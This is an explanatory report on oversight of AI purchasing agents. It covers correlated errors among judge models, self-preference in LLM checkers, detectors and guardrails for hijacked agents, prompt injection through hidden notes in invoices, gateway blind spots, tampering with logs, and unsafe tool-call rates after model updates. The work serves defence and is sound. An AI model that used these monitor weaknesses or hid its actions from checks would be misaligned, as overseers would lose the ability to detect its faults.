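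Evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from a different vendor helps. In Kohli's panel, models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger gap in a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Avoiding the agent's own model family is therefore sensible, but a buyer should not assume that models from two vendors judge independently.

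Differences in capability reduced shared errors more. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. A weak but independent checker may therefore be more useful for flagging possible faults than for deciding whether they are real.

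### Does a model favour its own work?

The panel experiments compare judges with each other. A checker built on the agent's model has a further problem, because it grades text that it might have written itself. Experiments up to 2024 found that models often rate their own output above that of others, which is called *self-preference*. Most of these experiments dealt with matters of taste, such as which of two summaries reads better, so it was hard to tell whether a judge that preferred its own output was wrong.

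In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge outputs on criteria that a program could verify and that didn't depend on taste, such as "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed an output on a criterion it had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own failures by its rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

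On the coding tests, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. It was about 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models, 6 for the open-weight GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Judges also favoured other models from their own family. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on these tests, agreeing with the program 97% of the time, so its ratio may be high partly because it passed very few of other models' failures. On the simpler writing instructions, the effect was significant for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on these instructions but did not eliminate it.

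Some self-preference is justified, since a model that writes better answers than its rivals should rate them higher. Studies have separated merit from bias in two steps. The first is to compare the judge's scores with an outside standard, which for code and mathematics can be a test or an answer key. Where neither exists, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" to stand in for an answer's true quality, and measures how far a judge's score for its own answer exceeds them.

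Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the second step. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so its vote may be little better than a guess. They therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge favoured that one just as much. They counted only the difference as self-preference. When they applied this test to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the results lost statistical significance. For instance, Llama 4 Scout had given its own wrong answers in a reading test a 35% chance of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models they tested are older or smaller than those a company would now choose as a checker.

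This correction weakens the claim that models recognise and favour their own text, but it gives little reason to trust a checker built on the same model as the agent. Such a checker matters most on questions its model got wrong, and Roytburg and colleagues find that its judgement on those questions is uncertain, whoever wrote the answer. The remedy does depend on why the checker fails. If it favours a familiar style, rewording the agent's output before the check might help. If it doesn't know the right answer, the operator needs a checker that does, or one that looks the answer up.

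*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to the case of an agent and its checker. It has six models verify answers to questions about medical images, and looks only at answers known to be wrong. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each model's errors were accepted, it finds that a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had produced the answer itself. If a verifier accepted one in five of the other models' wrong answers, it would accept between 37% and 68% of its own at these ratios.

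The size of the effect varies with the model and with how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Even the judge with the most negative bias on a scoring measure ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematical proofs, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own work. GPT-5 was also worst at spotting errors in Gemini's work, which suggests those errors were simply hard to see.

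### Does a different model catch more?

In the most extensive comparison, checkers from another model family worked best. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on solving problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, and on verifying solutions. It measured how much more often accepted solutions were correct than solutions picked without checking. This gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the checker came from another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

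Lu and colleagues suggest this happens because recent reasoning models already check their work as they go, so another pass by the same model mostly repeats a check that has already failed. In the Qwen3 family, 96% of outputs contained phrases such as "let me check". Lu's results support using a checker from a different model family more strongly than the panel experiments do. The tasks may explain the difference. Kohli's judges all answered the same question separately, whereas Lu's checkers read another model's solution, and if the two models are related, the solution's reasoning may resemble the checker's own.

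Evidence from reviews of code and documents is less clear. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer was no better than the original. The experiment may also overstate how well a model reviews its own work, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model.

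Which model reviews which can also matter. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's programs. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that had worked, while GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 of Claude's and broke 13. GPT-5.5 did far better reviewing its own programs, repairing 21 and breaking 6. An operator who switched to another vendor's reviewer only for independence could therefore make the results worse.

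Sometimes no available model can review code reliably. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) paired wrong programs with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request, and asked ten current models to review them. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Reviewers told the two apart in only 4–19% of pairs. The study limits this finding to the information the reviewers had, and a second model cannot supply a fact that neither model has.

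Human reviewers are another possible source of independence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses a test designed so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. The best AI reviewer caught 71.9%. Together they would have caught 82.1%, compared with 86% if their misses were uncorrelated. Solving the joint-miss formula for r gives a correlation of about 0.17, well below the correlations among leading models. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the result is a reason to keep some human review even where an AI reviewer finds more bugs.

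### The calculation for the purchasing agent

None of these experiments tests an agent that handles invoices. The table gives Ghanem's calculation of the probability that an auditor would find and report a fault that such an agent had already missed.

| Who audits | What the checker runs on, and what it reads | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Agent's model family; provider's logs | 5.9% | 5.9% |
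| Outside firm | Agent's model family; records that show tampering | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Other vendors' models and a fixed-rule program; attested records | 51.6% | 60% |
| Outside firm | Other vendors' models and a fixed-rule program; attested records | 77.3% | 90% |

If these figures were right, changing the checker's model and records would matter much more than hiring an outside firm. But Ghanem assumed the inputs rather than measuring them. Ghanem assumed that the agent and the checker each miss 10% of faults, and that when they share a model family, 90% of the checker's misses share a cause with the agent's. The checker would then catch only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. Ghanem also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%, so they would report 5.9% and 8.9% of the agent's missed faults, respectively.

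The third row also assumes that only 5% of the checker's misses have a common cause, a value Ghanem takes from an engineering standard for safety electronics. If other vendors' models resemble each other as much as Kohli's judges did, the internal team's figure for hidden instructions falls from 51.6% to 30.6%. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when Ghanem varies the common-cause share between 80% and 95% and the internal team's reporting rate between 40% and 80%.

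Even this range may be too narrow. A common-cause share of 90% implies a correlation of about 0.89, roughly twice what Kohli measured between models from the same company. With Kohli's correlations and the other inputs unchanged, an internal team would find about 30% of the missed faults using a related model and 33% using one from another family. *SynthAVE*'s correlations give 25% and 36%. On these figures, changing the model family still helps, but much less than the table suggests. A correlation of 0.89 may be right for an exact copy of the agent's model with the same prompts and tools, but neither study tested that setup.

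In Ghanem's tests, the arrangements kept their order across a wide range of miss rates as long as the assumed differences between similar and dissimilar checkers stayed large, but not when those differences were halved. The internal team in the first row finds no rewritten logs, whatever the common-cause share or reporting rate, because the calculation assumes that the provider's logs would show no trace of the change. The calculation gives a reason to ask which model a checker runs on as well as who employs the auditor, but nobody should quote its percentages as expected detection rates.

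It also leaves out false alarms, which can make a redundant check worse than none. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are faulty. A second check misses the same 20 and wrongly holds 5% of the good ones, so 951 get through. The share of faulty invoices among those paid rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, and someone has to deal with the 49 held payments.

Ghanem proposes replacing the assumptions with an experiment that plants the faults in test agents, has auditing agents with different degrees of similarity look for them, and measures how often both fail. An operator could run a small version on its own invoices. It would need to record each planted fault that the agent missed, since a checker's overall score gives little information about those.

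### Checks that use no model

A fixed-rule check is an ordinary program that compares facts and returns the same answer every time. For the purchasing agent, it could redo the matching and search past payments for the same supplier and amount. It has no language model that a hidden note could mislead, and an outsider can rerun it on the same records to confirm the result. In Ghanem's calculation, it finds every duplicate invoice, so the 60% in the third row is the share of findings the internal team reports.

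The calculation counts the program as catching no hidden instructions. This seems too harsh when the note was hiding an ordinary mismatch, because a program that compares the order price with the invoice price would find the difference without having to recognise the manipulation.

Such checks can cover much routine business. *CXBench* (2026), a test for AI agents in customer service, uses 53 hard rules on matters such as the order of events, permission to use tools, and whether the details an agent submits match those the customer confirmed. To pass this part of the test, an agent must meet every rule that applies, and the results identify any rule it broke. If a task refers to a rule that the grader does not support, the grader raises an error instead of counting it as the agent's failure.

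Rules that call for judgement still need another kind of checker. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends marking which rules a program can verify and which depend on meaning. In the purchasing department, a program can confirm that a delivery receipt exists, but a person or a model has to decide whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is plausible.

A fixed-rule program can also share a weakness with the agent if both read the same data. Ghanem cites a company that records the contents of public web pages, where 74 readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of its software. Those records were accurate but may have covered only the first part of each page. If a connector cuts off a long list of invoices like this, neither the agent nor the program will receive the rest. The program should therefore fetch the documents by a separate route where it can, and report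 how many it expected and how many it received.

The rule itself may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses explicit rules to control agents' access to tools, warns that a mistaken rule or a missing exception can still produce the wrong decision. The company that recorded web pages found that 294 of 298 changed pages had kept the same length, so a rule that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. A rule that looks for repeated invoice numbers will miss a duplicate if the fraudster adds a letter to the number.

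Having two people write the check separately helps less than it might seem. Ghanem describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *ToolGuardian* recommends testing rules on scenarios written by someone other than the rule's author, and deliberately altering the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes. For the duplicate-invoice rule, someone who did not write it should invent the fake invoices.

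## Can a governance layer be moved from one model provider to another?

*Portability* is the ability to keep the same policy, checks and records when changing model providers. Operators switch to save money or get a better model, but also because vendors retire models and sometimes cut customers off. A fixed rule against paying the same invoice twice works the same way whichever company's model runs the purchasing agent. Other parts of a governance layer depend on the model more than they appear to, and an operator may discover this only when it switches. An update from the same vendor can affect the layer in much the same way.

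### What moves and what stays behind

| Part of the layer | What carries over | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | All of it, unless it refers to one vendor's features | The new model may interpret it differently |
| Coded rules | The logic | The new agent may name or order its actions differently |
| Enforcement point | All of it, if the operator runs it in front of its own systems | A checkpoint inside the old vendor's platform stays there |
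| Trained detectors | The files, if the operator holds them | Catch rates and false alarms change |
| Tests | The cases | Recorded runs show only how the old model behaved |
| Identities and permissions | Accounts in the operator's own directory | Keys from the old vendor stop working, and their replacements may allow more |
| Logs | Past records, if the operator has a copy | New records may lack some fields, which breaks comparisons over time |

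Who hosts a part matters as much as how it works. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Evals, Agent Builder (a tool for assembling agents) and reusable prompts stored on its platform. It tells customers to move stored prompts into their own application code. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says this makes more work for developers but leaves nothing hosted for OpenAI to withdraw later. The user warns that switching to Google's Gemini would take more work than this migration, because it requires a new software library, a different way of calling tools and re-tuned prompts.

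Permissions can loosen during a move without anyone deciding to loosen them. Suppose the old agent's account could read supplier records but not edit them, and an engineer gives the new agent a general-purpose key to get it running. The policy text hasn't changed, but the agent can now change a supplier's bank details.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* argues for keeping the governance layer separate from the agent, so that engineers can test and reconfigure it without touching the model. In 1,000 simulated trials, its design intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. All the rule-checking designs it compared were equally good at filtering actions before execution. Detecting violations during execution was harder, and the proposed design did so 61.3% of the time. The paper is mainly about moving one agent into new surroundings, such as from a simulation to a real robot. An operator who changes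 provider keeps the surroundings and replaces the model, so these figures support separating the layer but do not predict how well a detector would work with a new model.

### One purchasing rule, written three ways

Suppose that when a supplier's bank details change, the purchasing department must hold all payments to that supplier until an employee has confirmed the change by phone. The operator can give this rule to the model as an instruction, write it in code, or train a classifier to recognise violations.

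The instruction takes seconds to copy to a new provider, but the new model may apply it differently. The old model may have required a note from an employee, while the new one accepts a supplier's email claiming that somebody confirmed the change yesterday. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a security framework called A2AS, which puts policies in the model's context and relies mainly on the model to apply them. A2AS's developers warn of "security reasoning drift", in which variations in a model's reasoning lead it to misinterpret a policy or only partly comply with it. Replacing the model is likely to produce more variation than running the same one twice.

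If the rule is written in code, a program looks up the latest change to the supplier's bank details at the moment of payment. If it finds no confirmation since then, it blocks the payment, whatever the model has concluded. But the program has to recognise these events. In AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, a component translates each action into who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to. If a new agent calls the payment tool by another name, engineers can change the translation and leave the rule alone. AgenticRei denies an action if no rule permits it or if the engine hits an error, so it also blocks any payment it fails to recognise.

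This default does not help if the earlier change of bank details is missing from the history, because the payment then looks routine. If the details changed on Monday under the old provider and the invoice arrives on Wednesday under the new one, the rule works only if Monday's step is still on record. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent's run as a series of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. That format is the same for every provider, but somebody has to transfer the recorded steps.

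A classifier learns from past runs that people have labelled as violations or not. It gives each proposed action a score, and the layer holds any action that scores above a threshold. It may catch cases that the coded rule misses, such as a letter with "updated remittance instructions" that the agent never records as a change of bank details. After a switch to another provider's model, the classifier and threshold stay the same, but the input changes. The new agent may write longer explanations, check the supplier's record twice before paying, or combine two steps, and any of these can shift the scores.

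Some rules also create duties. The department might allow a large payment on condition that someone tells the treasurer within an hour. Rego and Cedar, two policy languages in industrial use, can express whether the payment is allowed, but Joshi and colleagues point out that neither has a construct for duties, so the policy writer has to build one from separate rules. When AgenticRei allows the payment, it adds the text of the duty to the result the agent receives, and a separate component sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. The deadline and the alert work the same way with any model. Whether the agent tells the treasurer still depends on the model, so an operator who expects to switch models should have ordinary software send the message.

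A richer policy language can tie the operator to the software that runs it. Joshi and colleagues know of no production engine that handles duties as AgenticRei does, and AgenticRei is a prototype that only simulates credential checks. Simple lists of rules are easier to move, but their effect can still change. Many engines resolve conflicts by the order in which they evaluate the rules, so the same rules in a different order may allow a payment that they used to block. AgenticRei records a fingerprint of the loaded policy with every decision. After switching models, an operator could use the fingerprint to establish whether a change in results came from the new model or from an edited policy.

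Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026. Joshi and colleagues count it among the products that enforce policy when the agent acts, through a fixed-rule layer independent of the model. An operator can keep using open-source code after it stops buying from Microsoft, so the toolkit is easier to keep when changing providers than a hosted service would be. Someone still has to maintain the connections between the toolkit and each new agent.

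### What a gateway can and cannot see

A *gateway* is a program that sits between a company's applications and its model providers. Applications send their requests to the gateway, which checks them, adds the provider's access key, translates them into the provider's format and records the exchange. Engineers can then change providers by altering one setting instead of rewriting every application. Other gateways sit between an agent and its tools. Joshi and colleagues mention one from Cisco that enforces policy on calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool gateway suits the bank-details rule better because the payment passes through it.

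A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, and much of what a model does never leaves the vendor's servers. Vendors may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none at all. If the model searches the web or runs code on those servers, the gateway can record only what the vendor reports about those steps. A rule about the order of steps can then fail because one of them is missing from the record.

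Providers also run their own filters on requests and answers. When a provider refuses a request that contains a hidden instruction, the gateway records the refusal, but the record may not show whether the filter or the model was responsible. This can make an operator's own detector look better than it is. If the old provider's filter stopped the crudest attacks and the new provider's does not, the detector will have to catch attacks that it never had to catch before.

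A provider can change the model behind the gateway. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), from 1 December 2026 Google automatically routes requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. The customer's code keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. A gateway that recorded only the requested model would not show the switch. Where the provider's response names the model that answered, the gateway should record that too. Running a few fixed test cases every morning would also help reveal unannounced changes.

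Some monitors don't need most of the information that a gateway misses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes AlignmentCheck, in which a language model compares the user's request with the agent's actions so far and judges whether the latest step serves some other purpose. The model receives the name of each tool and the details the agent submitted to it, but not what the tool returned, so a hidden note in an invoice never reaches it. A gateway on the tool side could supply most of these inputs for any provider's agent. However, leaving out what tools return also removes useful context, such as a supplier's letter explaining why a payment is going to a new account.

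### Does a detector still work with a new model?

Few studies have measured whether a governance layer can be moved from one model provider to another. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that researchers have tested most guardrails in only one setting, although such classifiers are known to do worse on material unlike their training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* records whether developers tested earlier detectors on a second benchmark. It lists "no" for TraceAegis, MCPShield and SentinelAgent. It lists "partial" for Agent-Sentry, because its second dataset used the same agents and tools.

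In the same paper, a Llama model generated the agent records for one of the two benchmarks. One of the monitors may have been familiar with text of that kind, so the paper bases its main claims about that monitor on the other benchmark. A detector may likewise do well partly because it is familiar with the old model's output, and lose that advantage when the operator changes provider.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) compares guardrails across several models. GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls 16.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though its written answers were unsafe less often (9.4%, compared with 17.0%). An operator who approved this update based on its written answers would have more than doubled the rate of unsafe tool calls without changing vendors. The paper suggests that the training that made GPT-5.3 better at coding tasks also made it more likely to use tools of every kind.

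The best type of check also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its lowest unsafe rate, 2.4%, when the guardrail examined only text, compared with 6.8% when it examined each action beforehand. This is surprising, since the action is what does the damage. For financial transactions, unsafe tool calls rose from 4.5% to 6.5% with text-only checks. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a guardrail chosen for one model will suit another.

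How to retest depends on what has changed. If the detector runs on the old vendor's model and has to move, the operator can replay old labelled recordings through both versions and compare the results. If only the agent's model changes, the operator has to run the agent on the new model, plant violations and label what happens. Replaying the old recordings would not help in this case, because the same detector would give them the same scores.

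In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are forbidden. The operator keeps the detector's threshold the same when switching from provider A to provider B.

| Average per day | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions caught | 18 | 14 |
| Forbidden actions missed | 2 | 6 |
| Permitted actions wrongly stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Share of stopped actions that were forbidden | 15% | 4% |
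| Share of all actions judged correctly | 99.0% | 96.9% |

A supplier would most like to advertise the figure in the last row, but it falls by only two percentage points while the number of missed violations triples. False alarms also increase, so if a person needs three minutes to review each stopped action, the daily work grows from about 6 hours to almost 16. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve actions without properly checking them, so some of the 14 violations that the detector catches may still get through. The operator could lower the threshold to catch more violations, but would have to review even more false alarms.

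To find out whether the catch rate is still 90%, the operator needs enough labelled violations. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, this comes to 138.3, so the operator needs 139 violations. One day's violations are far too few. A detector that catches 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 70% to 97%, and 70% is its rate with provider B. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the operator needs 323 violations to measure it to within five points.

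Finding 139 violations in ordinary traffic would mean checking about 69,500 actions by hand, since only one in 500 is forbidden. Planting violations takes much less work, but they have to vary, because 139 copies of one fake invoice test little more than a single copy. An operator who wants the same precision for each kind of violation, such as altered bank details, duplicate invoices and hidden instructions, needs 139 of each.

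This is more than vendors ask their customers to do. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. That is a sensible way to check whether the agent still does its job. But in the invented example, a thousand representative actions would include only about two forbidden ones, which is too few to test the governance layer.

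### When a vendor retires a model or withdraws access

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI was due to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API, the interface other software uses to access its models, on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests that name a retired model will return an error and will not be switched automatically to another model.

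An error is easier to notice than Google's rerouting. But if the retired model was the one checking payments, the operator needs to have decided beforehand whether a failed check stops every payment or lets every payment through unchecked. Even a planned replacement can be awkward. According to TecAdmin, the replacement models do not accept GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, and one of them can call tools only through a newer interface. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 also changed from GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November to GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December, when a careful operator would already have been testing GPT-6.1 Sol.

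If an operator builds a detector by fine-tuning a vendor's model (training it further on the operator's own examples), the detector stops working when the vendor retires that model. OpenAI plans to end new self-service fine-tuning jobs for existing customers on 6 January 2027, so some operators will have to train a replacement elsewhere. No vendor can retire an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own server, but the best vendor models are usually more accurate.

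Retirement dates also depend on how the operator accesses the model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex on 23 December 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026), and says it will generally retire models two generations back. But as of 1 December, the older GPT-5.5 had no shutdown date in the API. A company whose staff run agents inside ChatGPT therefore has to retest on a different schedule from one that builds its own agents on the API.

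A vendor can also cut off a particular customer. Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose between several vendors' models. SpaceX, which had already absorbed the model developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would not supply Cursor with future models and intended to end its existing access, proposing 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The 76 days' notice was the maximum under the contract, but less than half the notice OpenAI promises when it retires a generally available model.

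OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, by then called Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections on how others may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and neither company disclosed the financial terms. Cursor's customers had no part in these decisions and spent three months unsure whether their tools would keep working.

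Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that developers could have connected Cursor to OpenAI with their own access keys as a partial fallback. The keys would have worked for chat and agent requests, but not for background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line tool. Background work gets the least human attention, so operators most need their checks to keep running there.

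Cursor was in a fairly strong position because OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, according to its chief executive, Michael Truell, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Losing access would have done much more harm to a governance supplier whose detectors all ran on one vendor's models.

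Such withdrawals have so far involved rivals. The newsletter article *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and revoked OpenAI's own access two months later. A model vendor is unlikely to cut off a manufacturer's purchasing department directly. The company that supplies the department's governance layer is more exposed, because a model vendor may buy it, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and other vendors may then see it as a competitor. European law offers little help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

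### Why being able to leave matters for independence

A portable governance layer helps an operator enforce its contract with a model vendor, even if the operator never switches. The contract may entitle the operator to timely incident reports, notice of changes and a copy of its logs. If the vendor is slow to provide them, the operator can complain or sue, but its most practical threat is to switch vendors. The vendor has less reason to hurry if it knows that switching would take the operator six months.

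A separate layer supplier can also depend on a model vendor. If its detectors work only with that vendor's models, or rely on data that only that vendor provides, the vendor can end the supplier's business by withdrawing access. The supplier may then hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the vendor. Asking who pays the supplier will not reveal this dependence, because the operator pays. A buyer should also ask which vendors' models the layer works with and what its catch rate is for each.

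A claim that a governance layer is portable means little until someone has tested it. An operator can run a small share of its work through a second provider throughout the year to check whether the rules still match the agent's actions and to collect new records for testing detectors. The operator then has to pay to test two arrangements instead of one, which is probably not worth the money for an agent that only drafts internal memos.

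### What a provider-neutral layer gives up

A governance layer that has to work with every provider can use only what they all make available, usually input and output text and tool calls, so it gives up any reasoning traces or internal signals that only some vendors offer. *RAIL Guard*'s results add to the case against a uniform layer, because if the best type of check differs between models, such a layer will be the wrong choice for some of them.

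Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector built for one vendor's model catches 18 of the 20 daily violations, and a neutral detector catches 16 with any provider's model. The operator changes provider once in the year, and the specialised detector catches nothing until engineers have rebuilt it. It catches two more violations than the neutral detector on a normal day and 16 fewer on each day of rebuilding, so both catch the same number over the year if rebuilding takes about 41 days. If it takes less time, the specialised detector catches more, and an operator with 76 days' notice might finish rebuilding before the switch. The operator could also pause the agent during the rebuilding. A neutral detector's ability to keep working after a switch is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to accept noticeably worse detection.

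A neutral layer is easier to justify when a company uses agents from more than one vendor. Kaptein and colleagues describe two agents that each stay within their permissions but together break a rule, a violation that can be detected only by seeing the steps of both. In the purchasing department, one vendor's agent might update supplier records while another vendor's agent pays invoices. The first vendor's layer would record a routine change of bank details, and the second vendor's would record a routine payment. Only a layer that records both could apply the rule about confirming the change by phone.

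Operators can choose a different design for each part of the layer. The coded rules, the history of steps, the permissions and the test cases lose little by being vendor-neutral, and having to rebuild them in a hurry would do an operator the most harm. Detectors gain the most from a vendor's special access, so an operator can reasonably use a specialised detector as long as the payment rules still work when it stops.

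## What does an operator need in order to hold the vendor and the layer to account?

If the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the genuine supplier will ask the operator for an explanation, and the bank or a regulator may too. The operator has the invoice and a record of the payment. The vendor may hold the model's reasoning, its filters' decisions and the date of its last update, while the layer supplier may hold the alarms and that day's thresholds. To establish who was at fault, the operator needs records that cover what happened, that the other parties will accept as authentic, and that it has a right to obtain. European law helps with some systems, but for most the operator must rely on its own logs and contracts.

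### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act calls an operator a *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent on a vendor's model and uses it under its own name can therefore be both.

The duties on logs and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products under EU safety law. They would probably apply to an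 agent that sifts job applications, but probably never to one that matches invoices, which is in none of these fields.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the choice of events depends on the system's purpose. Ghanem points out that the article requires logging but not a way to detect tampering.

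*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the operator's own duties. In the wording adopted in 2024, operators must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. They must also keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

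Article 26 covers only logs under the operator's control, which matters most when the vendor hosts the agent. It gives the operator no right to a copy of logs on the vendor's servers, so an operator could comply and still be unable to explain a decision. The six-month retention period may also be too short. If a year-end review uncovers a problem from ten months earlier, the operator may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

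A retention policy is not enough either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* finds that most mid-sized companies have one, but often cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An operator can test this by asking a colleague to reconstruct a decision from four months ago.

### How a record becomes hard to falsify

Suppose that on Monday the purchasing agent finds an invoice priced above the order and logs it with the status "mismatch". On Friday an employee who wants the invoice paid changes the status to "resolved". Whether anyone can detect the edit depends on how the operator keeps the log.

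If the agent writes its own log, it can omit or invent entries, and the employee can edit them. The first improvement is to have separate software record each action as it happens, in a place the agent cannot write to. But anyone with administrator access can still change the log, including the employee's colleagues in IT and the company that hosts it, and Friday's edit would leave no trace.

The next step is to link the entries. A *digest* is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same digest. The logging software calculates each entry's digest from the entry itself and the digest before it:

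*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, *h*ᵢ is its digest and H is the function that calculates digests. Changing Monday's entry changes its digest and every digest after it, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice if only that entry was edited. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate every digest from Monday onwards, and the new chain will be consistent. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain.

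Digital signatures can make this harder, depending on who holds the keys. The holder of a private key signs a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the private key is on the same server as the log, the administrator can sign the altered entries too. If the payment system signs each reply to the agent with its own key, the administrator cannot forge the reply, but whoever runs the payment system can.

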